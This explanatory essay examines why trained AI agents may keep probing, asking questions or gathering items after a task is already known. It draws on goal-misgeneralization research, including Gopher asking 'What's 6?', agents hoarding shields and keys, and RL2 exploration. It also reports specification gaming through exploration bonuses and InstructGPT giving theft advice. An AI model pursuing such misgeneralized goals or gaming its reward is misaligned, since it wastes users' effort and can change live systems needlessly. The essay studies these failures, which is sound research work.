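# Why trained AI agents may keep probing after the task is known

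## When an agent should stop probing, and why training may not teach it to

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. It usually starts out knowing little about its environment, so it must use some of its actions to gather information. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting exploration-exploitation trade-off, in which an agent that visits only a small part of its environment makes bad decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps investigating gives up reward it could have had immediately.

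Some agents train on a range of tasks and must first discover what each task is. A household robot may have to find the pans, and a coding assistant may have to read the files or ask what the customer meant. Training indirectly rewards these agents for asking, searching and testing, because they would fail without those steps. When such an agent later gets a task whose details are already supplied, it may go straight to work, or it may investigate anyway, which can annoy the user with questions or change a live system through a test call. There is limited direct evidence on whether trained agents keep this habit after training, and why they would.

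Probing means taking an action mainly to learn something, such as asking a question, running a search, making a trial call to a piece of software, or looking behind a door. It includes only what Amin and colleagues call directed exploration, in which the agent uses what it has gathered so far to seek informative actions, and not undirected exploration, in which it picks exploratory actions at random.

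The task is known when the agent has all the information it needs to act well, even if it doesn't know everything. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an agent facing a family of tasks needs to identify only the differences between them that change the best course of action. For example, a robot cook needs to know where the stove is. Looking at the decorations on the wall would reduce its uncertainty about the kitchen but wouldn't help it cook.

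### What a look is worth

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a measure for this. The value of information is the expected gain from acting after seeing a probe's result rather than acting now, before anyone subtracts the probe's cost. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised calculations of this kind in the 1960s. Write a for an action, U(a) for its payoff and r for the result of the probe:

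value of information = E_r [ max_a E( U(a) | r ) ] − max_a E( U(a) )

The value of information is the payoff of the best action given the probe's result, averaged over the results it might return, minus the payoff of the best action without probing. An agent should probe only if this value exceeds the probe's cost. We call a probe that fails this test needless.

Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and the agent may open only one. Before choosing, it can use a probe that reveals the right door but reduces its reward by 0.1. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, while probing first earns 0.9. The value of information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, five times the penalty for probing, so the agent should probe.

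Now suppose the agent leans towards one door, with probability p of being right. Acting at once earns p on average, while probing first earns 1 − c, where c is the penalty for probing. The information is worth 1 − p, so probing is worthwhile only while p is below 1 − c. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent should stop probing once it is 90% sure. This threshold for when to stop probing and act is its stopping rule. An agent that follows it accepts up to a 10% chance of opening the wrong door, but it would earn less on average if it held out for certainty.

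A probe can also be informative without being useful. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of the left door, and the only available probe is correct nine times in ten. If the probe points to the right-hand door, the agent's confidence in the left one falls to about 68%, but left is still the better choice. The probe has no value because neither result would change which door the agent opens.

To apply the rule, an agent needs a model of what the probe might return, and outside toy examples it often lacks one. A commenter on *value of information four examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that when choosing a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking among them, and that people cannot predict very well what their research will turn up before they do any. The commenter still found the concept of value of information useful, mostly for deciding when to stop gathering information.

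### The Bayes-optimal agent

The question of when to stop probing arises most directly in meta-reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, for one task. Meta-reinforcement learning trains across many tasks, so that the agent learns how to find out which task it faces and then do it. Beck and colleagues use the running example of a robot cook that trains in many kitchens and must then cook in an unfamiliar one, without knowing which cabinet holds the pots. An outer loop of training picks a kitchen, lets the agent work there for a number of episodes, and adjusts how the agent learns so that it collects more reward in the next kitchen. In the plainest version, opening cabinets earns no reward in itself, but the agent learns to do it because it needs the pots to make meals.

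An agent that decided perfectly when to probe and when to stop would be Bayes-optimal. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each task it might be facing, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. It then chooses the actions that earn the most reward on average over the whole run, counting both an action's immediate reward and the later reward its result makes possible. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing track with unknown grip. A Bayes-optimal agent first drives and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the surface is, although this lengthens the first run.

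The formal device behind the idea is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment: a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that determine the next state and the reward. The Bayes-adaptive version makes the agent's current beliefs part of the state, so that learning something counts as a move from one state to another. In the two-door example the belief is a single number b, the probability that the reward is on the left, and the best achievable payoff from that belief is

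V(b) = max( b, 1 − b, 1 − c )

for opening the left door, opening the right door, and probing first. At b = 0.5 and c = 0.1 the probing term is the largest. At b = 1 it loses to opening the left door. Nothing in the formula pays for knowledge as such, and that is the property that makes the ideal agent stop. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, describe a Bayes-optimal agent as one that seeks out data to reduce its uncertainty "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return". *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) offers a homelier picture, a caterpillar that may leave its present spot to see whether another has food. If the future matters enough to it, it goes and looks. On finding the place empty it returns and never leaves again.

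Whether to probe also depends on how much time remains. Suppose the reward stays behind the same door for several rounds, the agent learns its total only at the end, and probing subtracts 0.8 from that total. Over one round, probing yields 0.2 and guessing yields 0.5 on average, so the agent should guess. Over two rounds, probing yields 1.2 and guessing yields 1, so it should probe. Zintgraf and colleagues observe more generally that the right balance depends heavily on the time left. So an agent trained on long runs and then given short jobs might probe too much, even if its only mistake is about how much time it has.

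Beck and colleagues write that an agent needs no further learning or data once it has uniquely identified its task. They compare two agents that must reach a goal somewhere on a circle. One is given the goal's position and never needs to explore, while the other has to discover it and spends most of its effort walking round the circumference. The ideal agent would switch from circling to the direct path as soon as it was told the position.

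A trained agent may approximate this ideal. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports a very close match on simple tasks drawn from the training distribution, the range of tasks and conditions the agent met in training. But an agent is Bayes-optimal only relative to a prior, and here the prior comes from that distribution. If the distribution never included a task known from the start, training did not determine how the agent behaves on one.

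### Why two policies can tie in training

In the door example, one policy always probes and then opens the door the probe indicates, while another probes only when unsure. If no training episode reveals the door in advance, the agent is always unsure, so both policies take the same actions and earn the same reward. More training on such episodes cannot separate them. But if the agent is later deployed in a building where a reliable sign names the door, the first policy will still probe, even though the second would not need to.

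| Situation | Always probe | Probe only when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Training: no sign, probe costs 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deployment: reliable sign, probe costs 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Deployment: reliable sign, probe costs 5 | −4 | 1 |

Always probing wastes little when the penalty for each probe is small, but the same habit is ruinous when the penalty is large. If a probe subtracts 5 from the reward, the agent makes two mistakes. It ignores the sign on the wall, and it probes when it should guess even without a sign, because a guess earns 0.5. But if the penalty never changed during training, the agent had no more occasion to learn to weigh it than to learn to read the sign.

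Putting a few signs into training helps less than one might hope. If 1% of training episodes carry the sign, the agent that always probes still averages 0.9, and the agent that probes only when unsure averages 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901. The gap of 0.001 per episode is the share of episodes with a sign multiplied by the reward lost to a needless probe. At deployment, where a probe loses far more reward, the gap is 5, which is five thousand times as large. A perfect optimiser would still find the better policy, but actual training ends only near the optimum, and a shortfall of about 0.1% is a weak signal for it to act on.

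If probing doesn't lower the agent's score in training, the gap disappears regardless of the share of signs. Beck and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the first few episodes on each task don't count towards the score, so it is always optimal to explore throughout them. An agent trained this way has had no reason to limit its probing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the weak-signal argument. It considers an agent that might learn a proxy goal, one that usually calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal. A training situation is called distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can lose the agent a definite amount of reward under the intended goal. In the doors example, these are the episodes with a sign. Suppose total rewards range from 0 to 1 and training produces a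 policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. The paper proves that if distinguishing situations make up at most ε of training, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly once distinguishing situations become common. This is because a policy that goes wrong only in rare situations can lose, on average, no more than the share of those situations. The theorem shows only that training could accept such a policy. It does not account for the tendencies of real networks that make some acceptable policies more likely than others.

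In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in most training mazes, so the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. In a second environment, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training mazes there hold 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes hold 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned the wrong lesson collects keys it can't use. This is the paper's closest case to needless probing, because keys, like information, are worth collecting for what they let the agent do. Under standard training on randomly drawn mazes, the mouse misgeneralized in both environments until around 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In a third environment, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough. A small share of distinguishing mazes is therefore sometimes sufficient,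 but the share needed varied tenfold between similar environments. In all three, the mouse sees the whole maze and has no way to probe, so it would be rash to apply these percentages to doors and signs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training situations by looking for those with the largest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score in that situation. The adversary then finds the rare distinguishing situations by itself. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of the method they tried generalized correctly when only 1% of the mazes in the underlying pool were distinguishing. In the keys-and-chests task, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of regret were poor.

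The method has another problem with probing, as the door example shows. Regret is measured against a player who knows where the reward is, opens that door and earns 1. By this measure, the agent that always probes has a regret of 0.1 whether or not there is a sign. The agent that probes only when unsure has the same worst case, so the method does not distinguish between the two policies, and an adversary looking for the largest regret gains nothing by showing the sign. One could instead measure regret against the best that an equally uninformed agent could do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their guarantee needs roughly this kind of adjustment when the agent cannot see everything. One could also add episodes with a sign and a large penalty for probing, which would at least eliminate the most harmful needless probing.

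### Four explanations for a needless probe

Watching an agent probe a known task is not enough to determine why it does so. The tie between the two policies is one possible cause, but there are others, and they call for different fixes.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training situations but fails in new ones. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions for the new setting: the system has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The first condition separates this kind of failure from plain incompetence. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would bring out good performance.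 They do not require that the system represent a goal internally or desire anything. A habit of probing qualifies if the agent's behaviour amounts to competently carrying out the task "probe, then act".

According to Shah and colleagues, the problem starts when two settings of a network's parameters both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random values from which training starts. Their account does not predict which it will be, and they concede that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

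One of those examples resembles needless probing, although the agent in it isn't seeking information. The agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, though it had never been rewarded for collecting a shield. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, switched to apples. More varied training was enough to remove the habit in that environment. The same paper reports a case much closer to needless probing, in which a language model asked the user questions about a sum that had no unknowns.

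An agent may also keep probing because it cannot tell that it already has what it needs, which is a capability failure. In the building example, this agent cannot read the sign. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and it had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It followed the partner skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated penalties, even though its observations included those penalties. The intended response to the bad partner was to start exploring, so training can leave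 an agent probing too little as well as too much.

In the doors example, one would test for a capability failure by asking the agent to name the right door without letting it probe. If it names the door reliably, it had the information. It may still have a subtler inability, since an agent might report the words on the sign correctly without recognizing that they settle which door is right. Whether that is a missing capability or a bad habit depends on how much tuning it takes to fix, and the provisional definition leaves the boundary vague.

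The third explanation is that the reward was flawed, so training itself favoured needless probes. Suppose the designers feared that the agent would never discover the probe, and added a bonus of 0.15 for each use. With a reliable sign in view, probing now scores 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 and walking straight to the door scores 1, so an agent that probes has correctly learned to maximize its reward. Designers do use bonuses for gathering information. Beck and colleagues survey several, and acknowledge that many such rewards encourage behaviour that should not occur once training is over. The usual precaution is to shrink the bonus towards zero as training proceeds. Shah and colleagues call this kind of fault, in which the feedback is wrong, specification gaming. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback given is correct but compatible with more than one goal.

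The contrast is clear when the reward is a formula but less clear when it comes from people. InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This could be goal misgeneralization, if the model learned to be informative from harmless questions and then did the same when asked about theft. However, the instructions to the human raters put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so the raters may well have preferred such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues left the case open. They sort such cases by asking how the raters would have judged the alternative behaviour, here a polite refusal. If the raters would have preferred the refusal, the model misgeneralized, but if they would have marked it down, the score was flawed.

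The same question applies to probes. When a model asks its user a needless question, we can ask how the raters would have scored a direct answer to the request instead. In the doors example, we can answer this from the formula, since 1 beats 0.9 when there is no bonus. For a large model, the many thousands of human judgments used in training may not include one on the relevant comparison, and asking new raters today gives only an estimate of what the original raters would have preferred.

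Under the last explanation, a further check may be rational because the agent still has reason to doubt what it was told. If the sign is right 95% of the time, following it earns 0.95 on average. Probing earns 1 minus the penalty for the probe, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.05. At the original penalty of 0.1, the agent should trust the sign. An agent used to a penalty of 0.01 would earn 0.99 by checking, so it should check. An observer who assumed the sign was infallible would consider that same probe needless.

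Deciding how much doubt an agent should have is harder than the arithmetic suggests. A Bayes-optimal agent learns what to doubt from its training distribution, so if the signs there were always accurate, it will follow a forged one without checking. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the underlying trait as neutrality towards ambiguity, meaning that the agent acts in a new situation as if it knew the odds. Because people tend to avoid unknown odds, the paper suggests that the same aversion could benefit machines in safety-critical situations. It also presents training methods that make agents sensitive to ambiguity. A designer who wanted this sort of caution about unfamiliar signs would have to accept extra checks, some of which would turn out to be unnecessary.

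Varying the penalty for probing can show whether an agent probes out of doubt or habit. With a sign that is right 95% of the time, an agent that probes out of doubt should stop once the penalty exceeds 0.05, while one that probes out of habit continues. Making the sign more reliable should also reduce probing out of doubt, but not probing out of habit. A penalty of 5 makes the test much clearer, because no information in the two-door game is ever worth more than 0.5. No degree of distrust in the sign could justify probing at that penalty, so an agent that still probes has either failed to register the penalty or is not weighing it.

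## A language model that asked for the value of 6

The most direct published case of needless probing involves a language model doing simple sums. Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built in 2021. They gave it ten worked dialogues, without training it further, and let it continue with an eleventh. This is few-shot prompting, in which a model has to pick up the task from examples in its input.

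In each dialogue, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as 8 − j + k. The computer asks what j is, then what k is, then gives the result. Every example has exactly two unknowns, with values between −9 and 9 to keep the task simple. According to the two sentences above the examples, the computer handles expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for the values of any unknowns, and gives the result "when the values of all variables are known". The instructions therefore covered expressions with no unknowns, but none of the examples showed one.

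When the user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The user told it 6, and Gopher answered 8. For 9 − 8 it asked for the value of 8, and for −5 + 2 it asked for the value of 2. It answered both correctly after the user repeated the number.

To measure the tendency, Shah and colleagues generated 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. At each stage of the dialogue, they recorded how likely Gopher was to continue with "What's" or with "The answer is". With N unknowns, Gopher should ideally ask N questions and then answer. They report that it generalized correctly to one and three unknowns but asked redundant questions when there were none. They plot the probabilities but don't give figures in the text. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, DeepMind's blog post about the work (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), comes closest to stating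 a rate, saying that the model "always queries the user at least once" before answering. That may be a loose summary of an averaged probability, so the rate may not be exactly 100%.

### What the ten examples left open

Gopher did not simply copy the two-question format. If it had, it would have asked for both numbers in 6 + 2, and it would have asked only two questions when there were three unknowns. The table compares the number of questions Gopher asked before answering, in the dialogues the paper prints, with the number predicted by each of three rules that fit all ten examples.

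| Unknowns | Always ask two questions | Ask for each unknown, but at least once | Ask only for unknowns | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Gopher's questions match the rule of asking at least once. The ten example dialogues could not distinguish that rule from the intended one, because both rules lead to two questions when there are two unknowns. The training episodes could not distinguish the two door policies for the same reason: both policies fit them equally well.

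The examples fit more than one interpretation, and their layout may explain why Gopher followed the wrong one. In all ten examples, the computer responded to the request to evaluate something with a question. After the user supplied a value, the computer's next line was a question ten times and an answer ten times, depending on whether an unknown remained. A model could therefore learn to always ask a question first, but for later lines it had to learn to check for remaining unknowns. This is an inference from the prompt, and Shah and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, adding a single example with no unknowns should make needless questions rarer, because the first response would no longer always be a question.

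Some of the prompt did favour the intended rule. In the paper's sample prompt, five of the ten expressions include a plain number, such as the 8 in 8 − j + k, and the computer never asks for its value. Gopher asked for the value of 6 even though the prompt contained this evidence that numbers need no explaining, as well as a written instruction about when to answer.

### Which explanation fits

Gopher received no reward in this experiment, so the only equivalent of a flawed score would be flawed examples or instructions. The examples look sound because none contains a needless question. The instructions could be slightly stronger. Shah and colleagues give the intended goal as computing the expression "with minimal user interaction", but the prompt contains no instruction for the computer to keep its questions to a minimum.

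The score could also be to blame in a less obvious way. Gopher's original training rewarded it for predicting text, not for helping someone with a sum. After ten dialogues in which the computer always begins with a question, it is reasonable to predict that the eleventh will begin the same way. On this view, Gopher did roughly what its training had rewarded, and the mistake was to expect a text predictor to act as a careful assistant. The argument has some force, but a good predictor should also have taken account of the description at the top of the text, which implies that the next line should be the answer.

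Remaining doubt about the task is a weak explanation for the question. A cautious assistant might confirm an ambiguous term, but 6 has no second meaning here. If the user might have meant another number by 6, Gopher had as much reason to check the 2, and it did not. The answer would add no useful information, so asking was not worth any time or effort.

It is less clear whether Gopher could tell that it had the information it needed. In the 6 + 2 dialogue, it took the 2 straight from the expression and used it correctly, so it could treat a numeral as a known value. But it got five of the twelve printed sums wrong, including all three with three unknowns. For e + h − z + 6, with values of 6, −2 and 2, it answered −2 instead of 8. It got every sum without unknowns right, but only after asking its needless question. A direct check would be to start Gopher's first line with "The answer is" and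 see whether it completes the sum, much as one might ask the agent in the doors example to name the right door without probing. Shah and colleagues do not report doing this. It would be surprising if a model of this size failed on 6 + 2, but the check would be easy to run.

Goal misgeneralization, the explanation Shah and colleagues favour, fits the behaviour best. Gopher asked an intelligible question, used the reply and reached the right total. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as querying the user at least once before answering.

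### Where the idea came from

A reader of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the team's post on the Alignment Forum, asked how hard it had been to get the results. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, replied from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He recalled the team reasoning that a task might require a system to gather information, and that the system might then learn "that information gathering is valuable for its own sake". They based the exercise with expressions on this idea, and it "worked immediately".

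The team predicted the failure before seeing it, which counts in the result's favour. But Shah also said they had tried lots of other ideas that never became good enough to publish. One was that a language model summarizing news might learn that stating real-world facts is important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that had none. It did sometimes make up facts, but it mostly behaved strangely rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. The needless questions were one success among many attempts, in a set-up designed to produce them.

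The result also falls short of the original idea. A system that valued information for its own sake should prefer questions whose answers it doesn't know, and asking "What's 6?" yields almost no information. Gopher seems to have kept the habit of asking questions even when it learns nothing from the answers.

### The pattern-matching objection

A commenter on the same post argued that the paper's examples were failures of capability rather than alignment. The commenter found it awkward to say that a language model has goals, and attributed Gopher's question to "faulty pattern-matching" by a system that predicts the next token, or piece of text.

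Shah's closest reply in the thread was to a different comment, which suggested that competent misgeneralization happens in weird circumstances and isn't the default. He agreed about the systems of the time, because they weren't particularly general or competent, but didn't expect this to hold for future ones. He added that language models in weird circumstances still look competent in some ways, but behave weirdly enough that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them. He was conceding a lot about language models in general, although the expressions task was the case where the team thought a simple goal did fit.

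Independent evidence suggests that examples in a prompt can lead a model to copy them. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which tested models with one or three worked examples, reports an "imitation game" in which some models answered in the standard format and then began writing new questions. Those models were continuing a document, so their questions are not evidence that they wanted to know the answers.

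The two descriptions of Gopher are partly compatible, because goal misgeneralization requires no inner goal and pattern-matching could produce it. But they suggest different predictions. If Gopher was copying an opening line, a small change to the prompt's wording or layout might remove the habit. If it had something more like an aim of consulting the user, it should find other ways to ask when the usual wording is unavailable. Shah and colleagues did not run either test. Pattern-matching seems more likely, since it is the simpler account and explains the printed dialogues equally well.

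The habit also depended on the ten dialogues in the prompt, without which there would have been no reason to expect Gopher to ask "What's 6?" Its parameters did not change, and nobody rewarded it for asking questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that examples can fail to establish when a model should stop asking questions, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning would make needless probing a lasting habit.

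### Newer models

Gopher is an old model, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is on clarifying questions, and its results are mixed.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) classifies the unhelpful questions that language models ask when a request is ambiguous. In one category, the model has correctly worked out what the user wants but still asks for confirmation. In another, it asks about things the user named explicitly, which is close to asking for the value of 6. These requests, however, were partly ambiguous, so the model may have been right to ask something, but it asked the wrong question.

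*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports the opposite fault. Models that recognized an ambiguous question when told to judge it rarely asked for clarification when they simply had to respond. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This suggests a stopping rule that depends on whether extra material is present and very little on whether that material resolves anything. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), models built for step-by-step reasoning asked more clarifying questions than other models, but the study did not examine how useful the questions were.

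Results from older models may be a poor guide to newer ones. The GSM-Symbolic paper argued that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, because altering the questions sharply reduced their performance. *revisiting gsm symbolic do 2026 frontier models still fail*, a LessWrong post, describes repeating the test in March 2026 with models including Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was much smaller once the tester removed questions in which the added details might matter, so some apparent pattern-matching was a reasonable response to an unclear question. This doesn't explain Gopher's response, since 6 + 2 is clear, but it might explain why a modern assistant asks one question too many about a messy request.

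### Shields and keys

Two reinforcement-learning experiments are more relevant to whether a rewarded habit persists, although the habit is collecting objects. In both, an agent learned to collect something useful and kept collecting it when it was no longer useful.

In the first, Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The grid has 14 × 14 squares and starts with five each of apples, shields and monsters. An apple earns 1 point, and running into a monster loses 1 point unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. In the 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. They could see the whole grid, so they could see when no monsters were left.

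These agents did shift somewhat towards apples, so the habit was only partial, but they collected fewer apples and more shields than agents trained on the full 200 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. Too little practice does not explain the difference, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. The results are averages over eight agents of each kind.

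The reward was also correct throughout. The 25-step training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but it didn't penalize the wrong goal enough to remove it. Shah recalled that the team had to adjust the game quite a bit to get a clean result. At first the agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team had to make the monsters faster.

The second experiment is an earlier version of the keys-and-chests task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, so every key was worth having. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it needed only half of them and the detour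 delayed its reward.

The agent also occasionally went after the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This looks partly like a capability failure, since the agent had apparently mistaken a picture of a key it already owned for one it could collect. One agent can show both kinds of failure, even in a small game with a known reward.

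Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because collecting them was correlated with reward in training and happened more often than opening chests. More generally, they expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or give more frequent feedback. Probing could easily become such a substitute. If every training task begins with something to find out, every success follows a successful probe, and "probe first" is a simpler rule than "probe if the answer could change what you do".

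### What kind of variety training needs

More varied training has worked in other games too, sometimes with only a small change to the training levels. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learn to run right instead of going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at going for it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

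The behavior was harder to change in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then let its position vary within a growing region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The examples have to vary in the respect that matters. All of these games generate their levels at random, so the agents had seen many layouts, but the layouts did not vary in that respect. Gopher's prompt had the same defect on a smaller scale. Its ten expressions differed in their letters, signs and constants, but every one contained something to ask about. The obvious fix is to include expressions with no missing values, perhaps by pairing each original expression with a copy that supplies them.

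That repair may have a drawback in few-shot prompting. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) gave a language model examples in which an expert ran experiments to find out which property (colour, shape or texture) mattered. In one version, the expert always tried the properties in a fixed order. In another, it stopped as soon as it had found the answer and used what it had learned. The model did noticeably worse after seeing the expert that stopped. This may be partly because those examples contained fewer failed experiments to learn from, so a prompt that demonstrates stopping probably also needs examples of long searches.

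More ordinary training data may also help. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that follows instructions in the game Minecraft. When told to look up and punch a tree for wood, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data walked to a tree first. The developers noticed this in passing and called for more careful measurement, and the failure could equally be due to a lack of capability.

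When two goals fit the training data equally well, chance can decide which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, so it seemed to care more about colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and concluded that the agents detected the goal through one arbitrary colour channel. According to *colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement*, a forum post on the study, changing the random seed was enough to change the preference, with outliers as rare as 1 in 500. A developer who tests only a handful of agents could therefore miss the occasional one that probes needlessly.

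Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training but concede that designers will struggle to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. For probing, designers can easily name at least one kind, which is variation in whether the agent already knows enough. But this variation may be harder for an agent to use. Shields and keys are objects, and collecting them gives an agent no information. An agent can see that a grid has no monsters left, but to recognize a needless question it has to keep track of what it already knows.

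## Meta-trained agents in bandits and gridworlds

Agents trained with meta-reinforcement learning remember what they have found out so far. They also train on so many small, related worlds that researchers can watch their exploration begin and end. On the kinds of task they trained on, these agents mostly stop exploring once they have learned enough. They may not explore at all if exploring reduces their early reward, and this fault is better documented than exploring for too long. Researchers have much less evidence about what these agents do when they receive the answer at the start.

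### How total reward teaches an agent to explore

The agent in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) became the standard example. It is a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal state at every step. In the paper's hardest task, the agent searches for a target in a maze that it sees in first person. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 for every time step.

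The training program picks a maze and leaves the agent in it for two episodes, keeping the walls and the target in the same places. At each step, the agent's network receives the current view, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network's internal state carries over from the first episode to the second, but the program resets it before the next maze. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to increase the total reward over both episodes.

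Searching brings no reward in itself, as with the robot cook's cabinets. Each step of a search in the first episode reduces the reward by 0.04, like any other step, but the search leaves the target's position in the agent's internal state, which makes the second episode shorter. Training on the total reward across episodes therefore strengthens early moves that save steps later. It also favours exploring as fast as possible, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains, because more of the remaining episodes can then benefit. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent stores what it learns about a new maze in its internal state.

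The same training teaches the agent to stop searching once it has found the target. If the first search succeeds, the agent already knows the task in the second episode, and searching again would lose reward. Gopher's ten dialogues included no case where the task was already known. However, during training the RL² agent learns the target's location only by finding it, so it never practises using an answer that someone else supplies.

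Duan and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 new mazes. The agent from their best training run took 52 steps on average to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, and it succeeded more than 99% of the time in both. In 92% of the mazes, its second path was no longer than its first. Agents from other runs, which started with different random weights, did much worse.

Occasionally the agent found the target in the first episode but still explored in the second. Duan and colleagues say that it had forgotten where the target was, and they expected better training algorithms to help. If they are right, this is a capability failure. But their evidence is a drawing of the agent's path, and an agent that remembered the target and searched anyway could have taken the same path. A hidden-state classifier, a small model that reads information from a network's internal activations,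 could help test whether the target's position was still in memory, but they do not report such a test.

### Free episodes and the clock

RL² counts the reward from every episode, unlike the set-ups with free episodes at the start. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines K as the index of the first episode that counts. With H episodes numbered from 0, and G_i as the reward from episode i, training maximizes the average of

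G_K + G_(K+1) + … + G_(H−1)

Setting K to 0 gives the RL² arrangement. A larger K suits a robot that can practice in its owner's kitchen for an hour before its performance counts. The tutorial notes that free episodes let the agent take more risks, but training is wasted when those risks go wrong. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as explicit phases of exploration and exploitation.

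Suppose the two-door game has one unscored episode, in which the agent can probe up to ten times, and then one episode in which it opens a door and scores 1 if it picks the right one. The first probe reveals the right door. An agent that stops there scores 1, and so does an agent that uses all ten probes. If each probe subtracted 0.01 from the score, the agent that stopped after one would score 0.09 more.

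Free episodes could therefore teach an agent to explore for a set number of episodes instead of until it knows the task. This is an inference from the training objective, and none of the studies discussed here tests it. In training, the free period ends at about the time the agent has learned what it needs, so exploring until the period ends earns as much reward as exploring until the task is known. An agent that receives end-of-episode flags has the information it needs to count episodes. If a user later states the task at the start and every action matters, an agent that relies on this count would still spend its first episode investigating.

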